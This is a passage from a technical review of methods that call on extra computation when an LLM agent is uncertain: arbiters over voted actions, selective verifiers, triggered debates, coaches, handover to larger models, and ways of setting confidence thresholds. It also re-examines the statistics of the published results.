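Another of their comparisons accounts for difficulty better because it tests the arbiter and the plain vote on the same tasks. Where the average entropy of a run was below 0.3, the arbiter did worse than the vote by a net 4.4 percentage points. In the three groups with higher entropy, it did better by 5.6, 4.1 and 4.4 points. This supports leaving clear votes alone, although the benefit didn't keep growing as the votes became more divided. The runs are also grouped by their average entropy, so the comparison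 can't show what happened at the specific steps where the arbiter intervened. A direct test would be to return to each overridden step, carry out the action with the most votes instead, and compare the two outcomes.

### How much of the headline gain is noise

The 47.9% on WebArena-Lite is the highest of seven scores that Lee and colleagues got by trying thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8 on the test tasks themselves, so a lucky run would raise the reported score. With five votes, some of these thresholds are equivalent, because one minus the margin can only be 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

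| Threshold | Vote splits that go to the arbiter | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.3 | all except 5 | 45.5% and 45.5% |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | all except 5 and 4-1 | 45.5% and 47.9% |
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 3-2, 2-1-1-1, 2-2-1 and 1-1-1-1-1 | 44.2% and 44.2% |
| 0.8 | 2-2-1 and 1-1-1-1-1 | 46.1% |

Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 send the same vote splits to the arbiter, so the 2.4-point difference in their scores (four tasks) is not due to the threshold.

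Missing votes are unlikely to explain it. The program allows up to five retries when the model's output isn't a valid action, but a sample could still fail and leave only four votes. Even then, the paper's formula divides the number of votes by the number of samples requested, so one minus the margin would still be a multiple of 0.2, and no multiple of 0.2 separates the two thresholds. The thresholds could behave differently only if the program divided by the number of valid votes instead. A 3-1 split would then score 0.5.

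The scores with three candidates are similarly noisy. All thresholds from 0.2 to 0.6 call the arbiter at any disagreement, yet their scores range from 43.0% to 46.1%. Across repeats of identical margin rules with three or five candidates, the standard deviation of a score is about 1.3 points. With that much noise, the best of seven equally good settings would typically score about 1.8 points above their average by chance.

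The average over the seven thresholds, 45.6%, is therefore a fairer estimate than 47.9%. Using it reduces the gain over the majority vote from 5.5 points to 3.2. That is still larger than we would expect from chance, given these repeats, so an arbiter probably helps gpt-oss-120b on these tasks.

The evidence for skipping the arbiter in some disagreements is weaker. At thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3, the program skips the arbiter only when all five votes agree and the arbiter would have only one action to choose from anyway, so these two settings choose actions in the same way as constant arbitration. Both scored 45.5%, while the five higher thresholds averaged 45.6%. The separate test of constant arbitration averaged 42.8% over three runs. Each threshold's score corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 165, which suggests that it comes from a single run. Much of the published gap between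 constant arbitration and CATTS may therefore be variation between runs rather than a benefit of calling the arbiter selectively.

The best result for the entropy rule, also 47.9%, has the same problem. It used ten candidates and a threshold of 0.2. The smallest possible disagreement among ten votes is 9-1, which has an entropy of 0.33, so this rule too calls the arbiter whenever the votes disagree. It would not have prevented the mistake on the grocery site. Constant arbitration with ten candidates follows the same rule in practice, yet it averaged only 44.0%. The two are also equivalent in practice in the Qwen test, where CATTS with a threshold of 0.2 scored 38.8% and constant arbitration scored 35.8%.

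On Online-Mind2Web, CATTS beat constant arbitration by 4.6 points, or about 14 of 300 tasks. This is the better evidence for calling the arbiter selectively, because scores are less noisy on a larger set of tasks, but the choice of threshold may have inflated this gain too.

### When constant arbitration works

Arbitration at every step can succeed if the arbiter is good enough. Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mid-Harness* with TMAX-9B, a small model trained to complete tasks by typing terminal commands. They changed only the model that chose among TMAX-9B's candidate actions.

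| Arbiter at every step | Success with 4 candidates | Success with 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| TMAX-9B, choosing from a list | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, choosing from a list | 64.6% | 68.0% |

Without an arbiter, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time. Its samples evidently contained many useful actions that TMAX-9B could not recognise as useful. CATTS also uses the same model as agent and arbiter and has the arbiter choose from a list, an arrangement that produced almost no gain here.

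When TMAX-9B compared eight candidates two at a time instead of all at once, success rose to 54.8%. Eight candidates form 28 pairs, and comparing them produced about 126,000 tokens of output per run, while choosing from a list produced 600. Kang and colleagues then trained a copy of TMAX-9B on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons and used it only as the arbiter, which raised success to 57.1%.

Larger agents can benefit too. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta et al., 2026), a stronger model chose among four or eight candidates at every step of 89 terminal tasks. K2-Horizon, which has 375 billion parameters, improved from 73.3% to 77.9% with four candidates and 76.7% with eight. The much smaller Qwen3.6-35B improved from 47.5% to 52.8% with four and 55.2% with eight. These figures are averages over two arbiters, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

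Both arbiters tended to choose actions that edited a file or ran a test over actions that only read something. A similar tendency to favour visible progress may have caused the arbiter's mistake on the grocery site, but in these tasks it often helped. A language model reviewed a sample of runs on the harder tasks and found that K2-Horizon repeated failed actions in 24% of runs without an arbiter and in 8 to 10% of runs with one. Episodes were also 40 to 50% shorter with an arbiter, which fits the explanation for CATTS's low token count. Even so, the agent and arbiter together produced 3.6 to 8.7 times as much output as the agent alone. Bhandari and colleagues leave open whether arbitration at only a few steps would preserve the gains.

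### Checking selected steps in coding tasks

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) compares constant and selective checking more directly, in software repair. It used a small 4-billion-parameter model to score each action that a coding agent proposed. If the score was below a threshold, the program sampled alternatives and the small model picked the best. This trigger doesn't depend on votes, so the program can skip the extra samples at most steps, which CATTS can't do.

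Two agents were tested on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Costs are relative to the agent without checking and exclude the cost of running the small model.

| Checking | MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Every step, by the agent's own model | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Every step, by the small model before training | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
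| Selected steps, by the small model before training | 76.9% | 1.20 | 73.6% | 1.17 |
| Selected steps, by the small model after training | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

When the agent's own model checked every step, the cost more than tripled and success stayed the same. Comparing the third and fourth rows isolates the effect of selective checking, because the same untrained model does the checking in both. Checking selected steps scored 0.5 points higher with one agent and 1.1 higher with the other. These differences could be due to chance, but selective checking clearly reduced the cost, since the program checked only 8 to 13% of the steps. After training, it checked fewer than 4%.

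The choice of steps to check also matters. In a preliminary test with MiniMax-M2.7, Zou and colleagues checked only the steps at which the agent was finishing its work, about 4% of the total. The agent solved 76.6% of the tasks, compared with 76.0% when the program checked every step, and the cost was little more than half as high. Checks at fixed intervals did not help as much. It would be useful to run a similar control for CATTS by calling the arbiter at an equal number of randomly chosen disagreements. If this worked as well, the benefit would not depend on the size of the vote margin.

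### Limiting what the arbiter may overrule

CATTS protects a strong majority by not calling the arbiter. Another option is to call it but restrict when it can overrule the majority. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) tested this on single questions, using a 7-billion-parameter model as the judge. A judge free to overrule the majority scored 1.0 point above the vote on 500 GSM8K questions and 0.3 points above it on 300 HotpotQA questions. On a separate set of 30 HotpotQA questions, it scored 10 points below the vote, a difference of only three questions.

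They then let the judge overrule the majority on HotpotQA only if the judge's preferred answer appeared word for word in the retrieved documents and the majority's answer did not. If neither answer appeared there, the program could use a newly derived answer that did. Accuracy was 17.3%, compared with 15.3% for the vote and 15.7% for the unrestricted judge. The gain over the vote was six questions, and the low scores come from a weak model answering under tight limits, so the gain may not be the same size for agents.

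The principle could be applied to the mistake that CATTS can't catch. When nine of ten samples click on 12 and one clicks the arrow, the program could require the arbiter to quote the word "May" from the page and the user's request for June before choosing the arrow. On the grocery site, an arbiter would have had to find "Meat Substitutes" listed under "Pantry Staples" before overruling nine votes for scrolling. The drawback is that the program would have to call the arbiter even at steps where the vote is nearly unanimous.

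## Calling a debate, a coach or a larger model

The arbiter in CATTS can only choose among actions the agent has already proposed. Other systems use similar triggers to bring in new input from a debate, a coach or a larger model. In a debate, several model calls argue over an answer and may raise points the first call missed. A coach comments on the agent's situation but leaves the choice of action to the agent. A larger model takes over the step and may solve a problem that the first model can't.

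### Opening a debate when confidence is low

*Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) describes DOWN, a system that decides whether a question needs a debate. One agent first answers the question and gives its reasoning. DOWN then averages the probabilities of all the tokens in that response, and uses the model's reported confidence only if those probabilities are unavailable. If the score is above a threshold, the answer stands. Otherwise, two more agents answer the question, and each of the three writes a new answer after seeing the other two answers and their confidence scores. A vote or a judge then decides the final answer.

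A question takes one model call without a debate and six with a debate that ends in a vote. The team tested DOWN on 229 questions from StrategyQA, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions that require unstated reasoning steps.

| Model | One answer | Debate on every question | DOWN | Calls per question with DOWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 70.7% | 70.1% | 71.2% | 2.53 |
| Ministral 8B | 67.7% | 70.7% | 68.1% | 3.16 |
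| GPT-4o-mini | 78.2% | 79.0% | 80.8% | 1.92 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 80.3% | 80.3% | 82.5% | 1.07 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 78.4% | 79.9% | 77.7% | 2.64 |

DOWN clearly makes fewer calls than constant debate, but the number of questions it gets right is always within six of constant debate's total. Debate also cannot explain all of DOWN's gains over a single answer. Llama-3.3 70B averaged 1.07 calls per question with DOWN, which means about three debates in total, yet it got five more questions right than with a single answer. On MUSR, a set of 756 questions about short stories, the same model again held about three debates and got roughly 11 more questions right. Most of that gain must come from better first answers, perhaps because the two methods prompt for them differently.

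When a debate does take place, the confidence scores attached to the answers seem to matter. Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy fell to 68.1%, below that of a single answer, when the team removed the scores. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) likewise has agents state their confidence from 0 to 10, and trains them to calibrate their own scores and use the ones they receive. Lin and colleagues add that the value of a debate depends on the number of rounds, the speaking order, and whether agents see each other's reasoning or only their conclusions.

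A debate can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. One StrategyQA question asks whether 100,000 lolcats (captioned pictures of cats) could fit on a first-generation iPhone, and the correct answer is yes. In a system that always debates, the first agent answered yes, but its opponent objected that the operating system and apps also take up space, and the moderator changed the answer to no. DOWN's first answer had a confidence of 0.95, so the program kept it without a debate.

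### Letting a self-critique decide

High confidence is often misplaced, however, so *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) uses more than reported confidence to decide when to start a debate. It requires the model to give an answer, argue against it, and then make a final choice with a confidence score for each side. It then extracts 41 features of the text, such as hedges like "maybe", contrasts like "however" and sentence complexity. A small neural network combines these features with the reported confidence into one score. If the score is below 0.7, two agents debate before a judge.

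On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 76.6% right with a single answer and 81.9% when it debated every question. iMAD reached 82.0% while debating 13.5% of the questions, and used 1,300 tokens per question instead of 4,034. DOWN, with its threshold fixed at 0.8, reached 79.2% with 1,161 tokens per question. Across six question sets, iMAD started debates on 4 to 22% of the questions.

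Fan and colleagues also ran a debate on every question, including those iMAD skipped. On every set, debate corrected at least 86% of the wrong answers that iMAD sent to it, but it would have corrected only 25 to 38% of the wrong answers that iMAD did not send. The trigger therefore selected errors that debate could correct, while selecting by reported confidence barely did this in the earlier trivia experiment with Gemma. Fan and colleagues suggest that a confident wrong answer often rests on coherent but flawed reasoning, which is hard to correct through debate. The training labels recorded only whether the first answer was right, so the network did not learn directly which errors a debate would fix.

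The largest gain was on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 71.3% to 84.8%, compared with 76.4% when every question was debated. The debates that iMAD started changed about nine in ten of the correct answers they received to wrong ones. Accuracy still rose because only 3% of all questions had a correct first answer and went to debate. The starting accuracy is low for this benchmark, since GPT-4 scored 95.5% on it in an earlier test. A limit of 512 tokens may have cut some answers short, which would make them unusually easy to fix.

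### Debating answers that were already secure

Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, counted how many labels debate corrected and how many it made wrong on 2,407 pairs of statements from student essays. The task was to decide whether the first statement supports the second, attacks it or has no link to it. A manager model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, estimates the probability of each label. The model seems to write these estimates as numbers, which would make them a form of reported confidence. If the highest estimate is above the threshold, the program accepts that label. Otherwise, two debaters each defend one of the two most likely labels over two rounds, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro decides.

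| Pairs debated | Number | Changed for the better | Changed for the worse | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,407 | 249 | 236 | +13 |
| Only those at or below a confidence of 0.70 | 332 | 84 | 48 | +36 |
| The remainder | 2,075 | 165 | 188 | −23 |

The last row is calculated by subtraction, which assumes that the same debates produced both sets of counts. Debating only the least certain 14% of pairs gave almost three times the net benefit of debating every pair. A split as uneven as 84 to 48 would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time. The small net loss among the remaining pairs could be due to chance, but those debates used most of the computation and produced no net benefit.

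The same trend appears when Baba and Chudziak group the changes by the manager's confidence margin. Below a margin of 0.6, debate improved 54 labels and worsened 41. Above 0.8, it changed 49 labels, 62% of them for the worse. Most changes fell between these bands, where gains and losses were nearly equal. Neither outer band alone is conclusive, but the trend fits the break-even formula, since the manager is usually right when its confidence is high. The debate format adds to the risk because one debater must defend the second most likely label, even when it is very unlikely, and a plausible argument for that label can mislead the judge.

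The best threshold is less certain than it appears from the table. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.75 increased the share of pairs debated from 14% to 48%, so the manager's estimates for about a third of all pairs fell within that range. The F1 averaged equally over the three labels dropped from 0.585 to 0.571, but the F1 weighted by label frequency rose from 0.672 to 0.680. The drop in the first measure came entirely from the "attack" label, which applies to only 42 pairs.

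The contribution of the arguments themselves is also unclear. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, given the judge's definitions, reached an equally averaged F1 of 0.578, compared with 0.562 for the manager and 0.585 for selective debate. Much of the improvement may therefore come from using a larger model as judge. Baba and Chudziak cite a 2025 analysis by Choi and colleagues, which found that most of the benefit of multi-agent debate came from majority voting.

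### Feedback from a coach

In *Improving LLM Reasoning under Uncertainty with Coach-Player Multi-agent*, a player model chooses actions in ALFWorld, and the program calls a coach inside the agent's loop only when the player's uncertainty is high. The program measures uncertainty by combining the margin between the top two options with normalised entropy (entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1), rather than using a verbal report from the player. It immediately adds the coach's feedback to the player's context. According to *Player-Coach Teamwork*, a second abstract on the system, the coach may clarify the goal or point out an observation that the player overlooked.

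Both abstracts report that the system succeeded more often and had shorter episodes than single agents, without extra training. Neither gives the size of the gain, how often the program called the coach or what the calls cost, so the system can't be ranked against the others.

In principle, a coach can help where an arbiter can't, because it can point out that the page shows May even when every candidate action is a click on 12. But when the candidates all agree, uncertainty appears low, so the program would probably not call the coach.

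### A second opinion from the same model

Like a model criticising itself, a coach or debater that runs on the agent's own model has the same knowledge gaps as the agent. New instructions can direct it to check the month, but it may still repeat the agent's error.

In the single-model debates run by Eo and colleagues, all three agents used the same model at temperature 0, so their first answers should have been nearly identical, although the results suggest some variation. Eo and colleagues also tested Self-Refine with six calls per question. On StrategyQA, it was no more accurate than a single answer for any of the five models.

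With constant debate among copies of one model, 40 to 50% of the changes between right and wrong answers were corrections. With a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3 70B and Qwen-2.5 72B, the share was 69%. This supports using different models, but the program chose the first agent at random, so some of the difference may come from a stronger model correcting a weaker one.

### Handing the step to a larger model

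A larger model can add ability as well as a different view. In the system that Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) present in *ReDAct*, a small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. The program then measures its uncertainty from the probabilities of the action's $L$ tokens:

$$U = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\ln p(y_i),$$

where $p(y_i)$ is the probability of token $i$ given the text before it. The team calls this measure perplexity, although strictly it is the logarithm of perplexity. An action of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.40. If the score exceeds a threshold, a larger model reasons about the step from scratch and chooses the action. The small model then resumes control.

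The team chose this signal after GPT-5.2 labelled 2,411 ALFWorld steps as useful or not. Three measures based on the action's token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71. The same measures applied to the reasoning reached 0.60 to 0.68, and measures that compared repeated samples reached at most 0.67, despite needing more computation. The team didn't include reported confidence in this comparison.

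Two related systems use other signals. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) trains a classifier on token probabilities, agreement among samples, and the format and risk of the proposed action. *AgentCollab* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the model write at each step, as true or false, whether the run is making progress. If it writes false, a larger model takes over for several steps, and for longer after repeated failures. The larger model also handles the start of each run.

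All three studies included a control that called the larger model at random steps.

| Study and task | Small model alone | Random handover | Triggered handover | Larger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piatrashyn and colleagues, ALFWorld | 68.3% | 77.0% | 80.8% | 78.3% |
| Piatrashyn and colleagues, MiniGrid | 85.5% | 93.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| Younesi, multi-step office tasks | 48.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% | 82.0% |
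| Gao and colleagues, Chinese web research | 18.3% | 22.3% | 33.9% | 34.6% |

In the first three rows, random handover produced more than half of the improvement. On ALFWorld, for example, Qwen3-80B gained 12.5 points with help from GPT-5.2, and random handover accounted for 8.7 of them. The trigger added the other 3.8 points, or 15 of 400 episodes, which could be chance. Triggered handover beat GPT-5.2 alone by even less. On MiniGrid, a set of grid puzzles with a key and a door, triggered handover scored lower than the larger model.

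The saving is much clearer. About 15% of steps went to the larger model, and the 400 ALFWorld episodes cost \$16.25, compared with \$9.22 for Qwen3-80B alone and \$45.21 for GPT-5.2 alone. Random handover cost slightly less, at \$14.15. The triggered calls tended to come late in an episode, when the history was longer and each call included more text. Piatrashyn and colleagues attribute this timing to the small model becoming more uncertain as it goes further down a poor path. Many handovers may therefore rescue a failing run instead of preventing the first error, which is of limited use if the agent has already done something hard to reverse, such as paying for train tickets.

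Younesi's classifier sent 30% of actions from a model with 1.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion. Its nine-point lead over random handover was not statistically significant (p = 0.108). Choosing one model for the whole task, with the same share of actions going to the larger one, scored 57.0%. The classifier's 12-point lead over this method is better evidence that deciding step by step is useful.

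Gao and colleagues report the largest advantage over random switching, and their system came within a point of the larger model's accuracy while running 1.36 times as fast. The advantage can't all be attributed to the verbalised reports, because the random control also lacked the opening phase and the sustained takeovers. Still, the reports seem to have been fairly reliable, with a false-progress rate of about 3% in this system and 7% in a second one. Progress may be easier to judge than the correctness of an action, because a stalled search leaves visible signs in the log.

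Mixing model families brought no further gain in this test. Pairs from the same family scored 32.4% and 33.9%, and mixed pairs scored 31.9% and 32.6%, so the larger model's ability seems to have mattered more than any difference in training between the two models. How the small model decides when to pass a decision on also matters. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) reports that models differ widely in this, and that when a small model and a larger one come from the same family, one can overestimate its own accuracy while the other underestimates it.

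*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) identifies confidently wrong predictions as the main obstacle to this kind of handover, because they don't trigger it.

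## Setting the threshold

No threshold catches an error that the agent makes with full confidence or repeats in every sample. For other steps, the builder has to decide how low the confidence or how divided the vote must be before reflection is worth the extra computation.

### When reflection pays

The earlier break-even formula described groups of cases and left out the resources reflection uses. A simple model of a single step can include them. Let $q$ be the chance that the proposed action is right, $f$ the chance that reflection fixes a wrong action, and $b$ the chance that it breaks a right one. Let $c$ be the value of the resources one reflection uses, on a scale where a right action is worth 1. If $c$ is 0.05, twenty reflections use resources worth as much as one right action.

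Without reflection, the action is right with probability $q$. With reflection, the probability is $q(1-b) + (1-q)f$. Reflection therefore pays when

$$(1-q)f - qb > c, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q < \frac{f-c}{f+b}.$$

With $f=0.4$, $b=0.1$ and $c=0.05$, the threshold is $0.35/0.5 = 0.7$. Reflection has a net gain of 0.10 when $q$ is 0.5 and a net loss of 0.10 when $q$ is 0.9. The choice matters little close to the threshold, since reflecting when $q$ is 0.75 loses only 0.025.

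The threshold is sensitive to the repair rate $f$. It would drop to 0.5 if $f$ were 0.2 instead of 0.4. In *REIN* (2026), a method that trains models to review their drafts and withhold unreliable answers, reflection fixed 82 of 747 wrong drafts and broke 22 of 2,454 right ones, so $f$ was 0.11 and $b$ was 0.009. If reflection had no cost, it would be worthwhile whenever $q$ was below 0.92. At a cost of 0.05, the threshold would be only 0.50.

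*Beyond Surface Alignment* gives a reason to doubt the model's assumption that $f$ and $b$ are the same for every $q$. On HotpotQA questions that people rated easy, reflection helped only when most of the LLM's sampled answers were wrong but at least one was right. When all of them were wrong, the LLM probably lacked the knowledge to fix its answer. The best rule for such questions would have a lower limit as well as an upper one.

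The model also assumes that reported confidence is calibrated, so that it can be used as $q$. If it isn't, the builder can measure how often the agent was right at each reported value in past steps, and set the threshold where that success rate crosses 0.7. The same method works for votes, with $q$ as the leading action's success rate at a given vote split and the arbiter in place of reflection.

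### How often a confidence threshold fires

Zhang and colleagues, who developed AUQ, tried four thresholds on the 140 ALFWorld tasks. The table shows the results for agents that could read their full history. These agents succeeded more often than in the main test, probably because the team used a stronger model.

| Threshold | Steps that triggered reflection | Reported model calls | Total steps | Success |
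|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 35.2% | 1,013 | 2,880 | 87.1% |
| 0.85 | 35.5% | 1,000 | 2,814 | 87.9% |
| 0.90 | 77.3% | 2,097 | 2,717 | 92.1% |
| 0.95 | 82.8% | 2,201 | 2,661 | 90.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 more than doubled the trigger rate and the reported number of calls. The agent solved six more tasks, which could be due to chance, and at 0.95 it no longer solved three of them.

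The reported number of calls is lower than the number of steps, so it must leave some calls out. It seems to count only reflections, because it almost exactly equals the trigger rate multiplied by the number of steps. If so, the total should also include a first call for every step and three to nine calls for each reflection. Counted this way, moving the threshold to 0.90 raised the total by 55 to 83%, and each additional success took at least 530 calls.

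Zhang and colleagues consider a threshold of 0.90 the best compromise and warn that costs rise exponentially above it. With full history, however, reflections increased steeply just below 0.90 and by only 5% between 0.90 and 0.95.

Among agents that saw only their last five steps, success rose from 72.9% to 82.9% between thresholds of 0.80 and 0.85. The trigger rate fell from 46.5% to 43.3%, so more frequent reflection can't explain the gain. The threshold also determines when a reflection path stops revising its answer, so a higher setting may have made each reflection more thorough, but some of the difference may be chance.

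### Why the trigger rate jumps

We would expect a jump from 35.5% to 77.3% if the agent reported only a few round numbers. A report of exactly 0.85 passes at a threshold of 0.85 and fails at 0.90. Subtracting each trigger rate from the next gives a rough distribution of the reports.

| Reported confidence | Implied share of steps |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | 35.2% |
| 0.80 to just under 0.85 | 0.3% |
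| 0.85 to just under 0.90 | 41.8% |
| 0.90 to just under 0.95 | 5.5% |
| 0.95 or higher | 17.2% |

These shares are approximate because each threshold was tested in a separate run, in which the agent took different steps. Even so, a smooth distribution would be unlikely to put 0.3% of reports in one band and 41.8% in the next.

Direct evidence that confidence ratings cluster comes from tests on single questions. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78 to 92% of its reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. GPT-5.2 reported 95 on 42.1% of questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68.4%. None of the six models reported 85 most often, so the study supports clustering in general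 but doesn't confirm where AUQ's agent clustered.

Because confidence scores cluster at a few values, only a few choices of threshold give different results. A threshold between two clusters is safer than one set exactly on a common value, where changing "below 0.85" to "0.85 or below" could send two-fifths of the steps to reflection.

A coarser scale may improve the signal. All the models Dai and Wang tested gave more informative confidence ratings on a 0 to 20 scale than on a 0 to 100 scale. Their measure compares how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well the model does the task, and the ideal value is 1. GPT-5.2 improved from 0.92 to 0.95, and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 didn't help, because the models kept choosing numbers near the top.

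### Tuning a vote threshold on a few tasks

Lee and colleagues ran a similar sweep for CATTS on WebArena-Lite. With ten candidates per step, the success rates were as follows.

| Threshold | Entropy rule | Margin rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 47.9% | 45.5% |
| 0.3 | 46.7% | 42.4% |
| 0.4 | 44.2% | 46.1% |
| 0.5 | 45.5% | 44.8% |
| 0.6 | 46.1% | 44.2% |
| 0.7 | 47.3% | 44.2% |
| 0.8 | 45.5% | 46.1% |

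Neither column has a clear peak, and the margin rule's worst score is next to one of its two best. Much of the variation could be due to noise between runs, which also produced different scores for equivalent rules with five candidates.

Lee and colleagues then examined how many tasks a builder needs to tune the threshold. In each of 200 rounds, they drew a random share of the tasks and chose the threshold that scored best on them. They then compared that threshold's score on the whole benchmark with the best single threshold's score. The table shows the average loss in percentage points.

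| Benchmark and rule | 10% of tasks used for tuning | 50% of tasks used for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite, entropy | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| WebArena-Lite, margin | 1.01 | 0.55 |
| Online-Mind2Web, entropy | 1.08 | 0.49 |
| Online-Mind2Web, margin | 1.81 | 0.56 |

The paper concludes that tuning the threshold on 10% of the tasks loses at most 1.1 points, but it reports a loss of 1.81 points for the margin rule on Online-Mind2Web.

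Tuning the threshold on about 16 tasks was only slightly better than choosing one at random. On WebArena-Lite, tuning lost one point with either rule, while a random choice among the seven thresholds loses an average of 1.7 points with the entropy rule and 1.3 with the margin rule. Tuning therefore gained 0.7 and 0.3 points. These gains are overstated because the final score included the tasks used for tuning. The rounds also reused the same recorded runs, so if a threshold did well on a task by chance during tuning, the same result counted in its favour again in the test. New runs on separate tasks would give a fairer estimate.

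Lee and colleagues recommend a default threshold of 0.5 for builders with no data. On WebArena-Lite, that setting averaged 44.3% across both rules and all four candidate counts, while the average over all seven thresholds was 44.9%. The default is reasonable only because no other threshold is clearly better.

Using a separate threshold for each website, with half of the tasks used for tuning, beat the best single threshold on WebArena-Lite by 2.1 points with the entropy rule and 1.6 with the margin rule. Websites may well need different thresholds, but the same flaw in the test matters more here. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on five sites, so tuning on 10% of them uses only about three tasks per site. With so few tasks, which of the seven thresholds does best depends largely on luck, and that luck then counts towards the final score.

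### Thresholds with a guarantee

A builder may prefer to state an acceptable error rate and derive the threshold from it. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this for debates about multiple-choice questions. Three models debate for up to four rounds. After each round, the program averages the probabilities they give to each option and records the leading option's probability and its margin over the runner-up. It then accepts the leading option, continues the debate or, after the last round, passes the question to a person.

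To make this decision, the program looks up the $k$ most similar cases in a set of past debates with known answers. It calculates the share $\hat q_k$ in which the leading option was right, then subtracts two safety margins to get a cautious estimate of reliability:

$$L = \max_k\left[\hat q_k - s_k - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(TK/\delta)}{2k}}\right].$$

The term $s_k$ allows for differences between the past cases and the new one. The square root allows for luck in a sample of $k$ cases. Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $K$ is the number of sample sizes tried, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the estimate is too high. The team used four rounds, samples of 128, 256 and 512 cases, and $\delta = 0.03$. With 128 cases, the square root is 0.15, so $L$ can't exceed 0.85 even if the models were right in every case. Reaching 0.95 with a perfect record would take about 1,200 similar cases.

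The threshold for $L$ comes from an error budget $\beta$, the largest acceptable share of questions on which the program accepts a wrong answer. The team divides it into three parts:

$$\beta = \delta + \alpha + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$, set to 0.02, allows for information lost by reducing a debate to two numbers. The remainder, $\alpha$, is the maximum chance of error allowed when the program accepts an answer, so it accepts when $L \ge 1-\alpha$. With a budget of 0.38, $\alpha$ is 0.33 and the threshold is 0.67.

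| Question set | Questions | Error after the last round | Error budget | Answers accepted | Accuracy when accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 8,678 | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% | 3.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8,312 | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% | 4.4% |
| ARC | 2,590 | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% | 2.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,395 | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% | 3.0% |
| MuSR | 756 | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 70.3% | 2.7% |
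| GPQA | 546 | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 82.5% | 9.4% |

The program's error rate stayed far below its budget on every set. But each budget was larger than the models' error rate after the last round, so accepting every final answer would also have met it. The low error rates come from the cautious safety margins and are much lower than the guarantee ensures. On MuSR, one of the two small sets, the program accepted answers in only two of ten random splits of the data. Wang and colleagues regard the large budgets for MuSR and GPQA as a sign of insufficient data, not as safe settings.

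The guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble the past ones and that the allowances $s_k$ and $\varepsilon$ are large enough. The team's checks can show that an allowance is too small but can't prove that it is large enough. *From Debate to Decision*, by Wang, Xie and colleagues, presents a second method, which is meant to give a guarantee that holds for any distribution of the data.

An ordinary confidence threshold selected answers about as well as Wang and colleagues' method. When they tuned one to accept the same share of questions, its accuracy was within 0.4 points of the method's on the four larger sets. The advantage of their method is that the builder can choose the error budget in advance.

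Applying this to an agent would require guarantees for whole episodes. If 2% of steps end in an accepted error and the errors are independent, about a third of 20-step episodes will contain at least one. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) calibrates on whole episodes. In this method, a small model stops reasoning once its intended action has settled, and passes the step to a larger model if the action's token probabilities are too low. Separate thresholds control the stopping and the handover, but they interact because longer reasoning can make the small model overconfident and prevent a handover.

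Their program tests many pairs of thresholds and keeps only those with strong evidence of meeting two targets. On a set of Python problems, the targets were a success rate of at least 69% and no more than 70% of steps passed to the larger model, with 90% certainty that the chosen pair met both. The program tested 45 pairs on about 154 problems, so some pairs could have met the targets by luck. To guard against this, it required a wider margin. By a rough calculation, the agent had to solve nearly 80% of the problems using a pair for that pair to qualify for the 69% guarantee. If no pair qualifies, the small model works alone, which stays within the limit on handovers but doesn't guarantee the success rate.

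### When the model or the task changes

Both guarantees apply only while new cases resemble the calibration data, and changing the model can break that condition immediately. If an agent reflects whenever its reported confidence is below 96 out of 100, it would reflect on at least 42% of GPT-5.2's answers to Dai and Wang's questions, but on at most 32% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Yet GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when it reported 95, while Gemini was right only 79% of the time when it reported 100. After a switch from GPT-5.2 to Gemini, the trigger would therefore skip answers that were more likely to be wrong than those it used to select.

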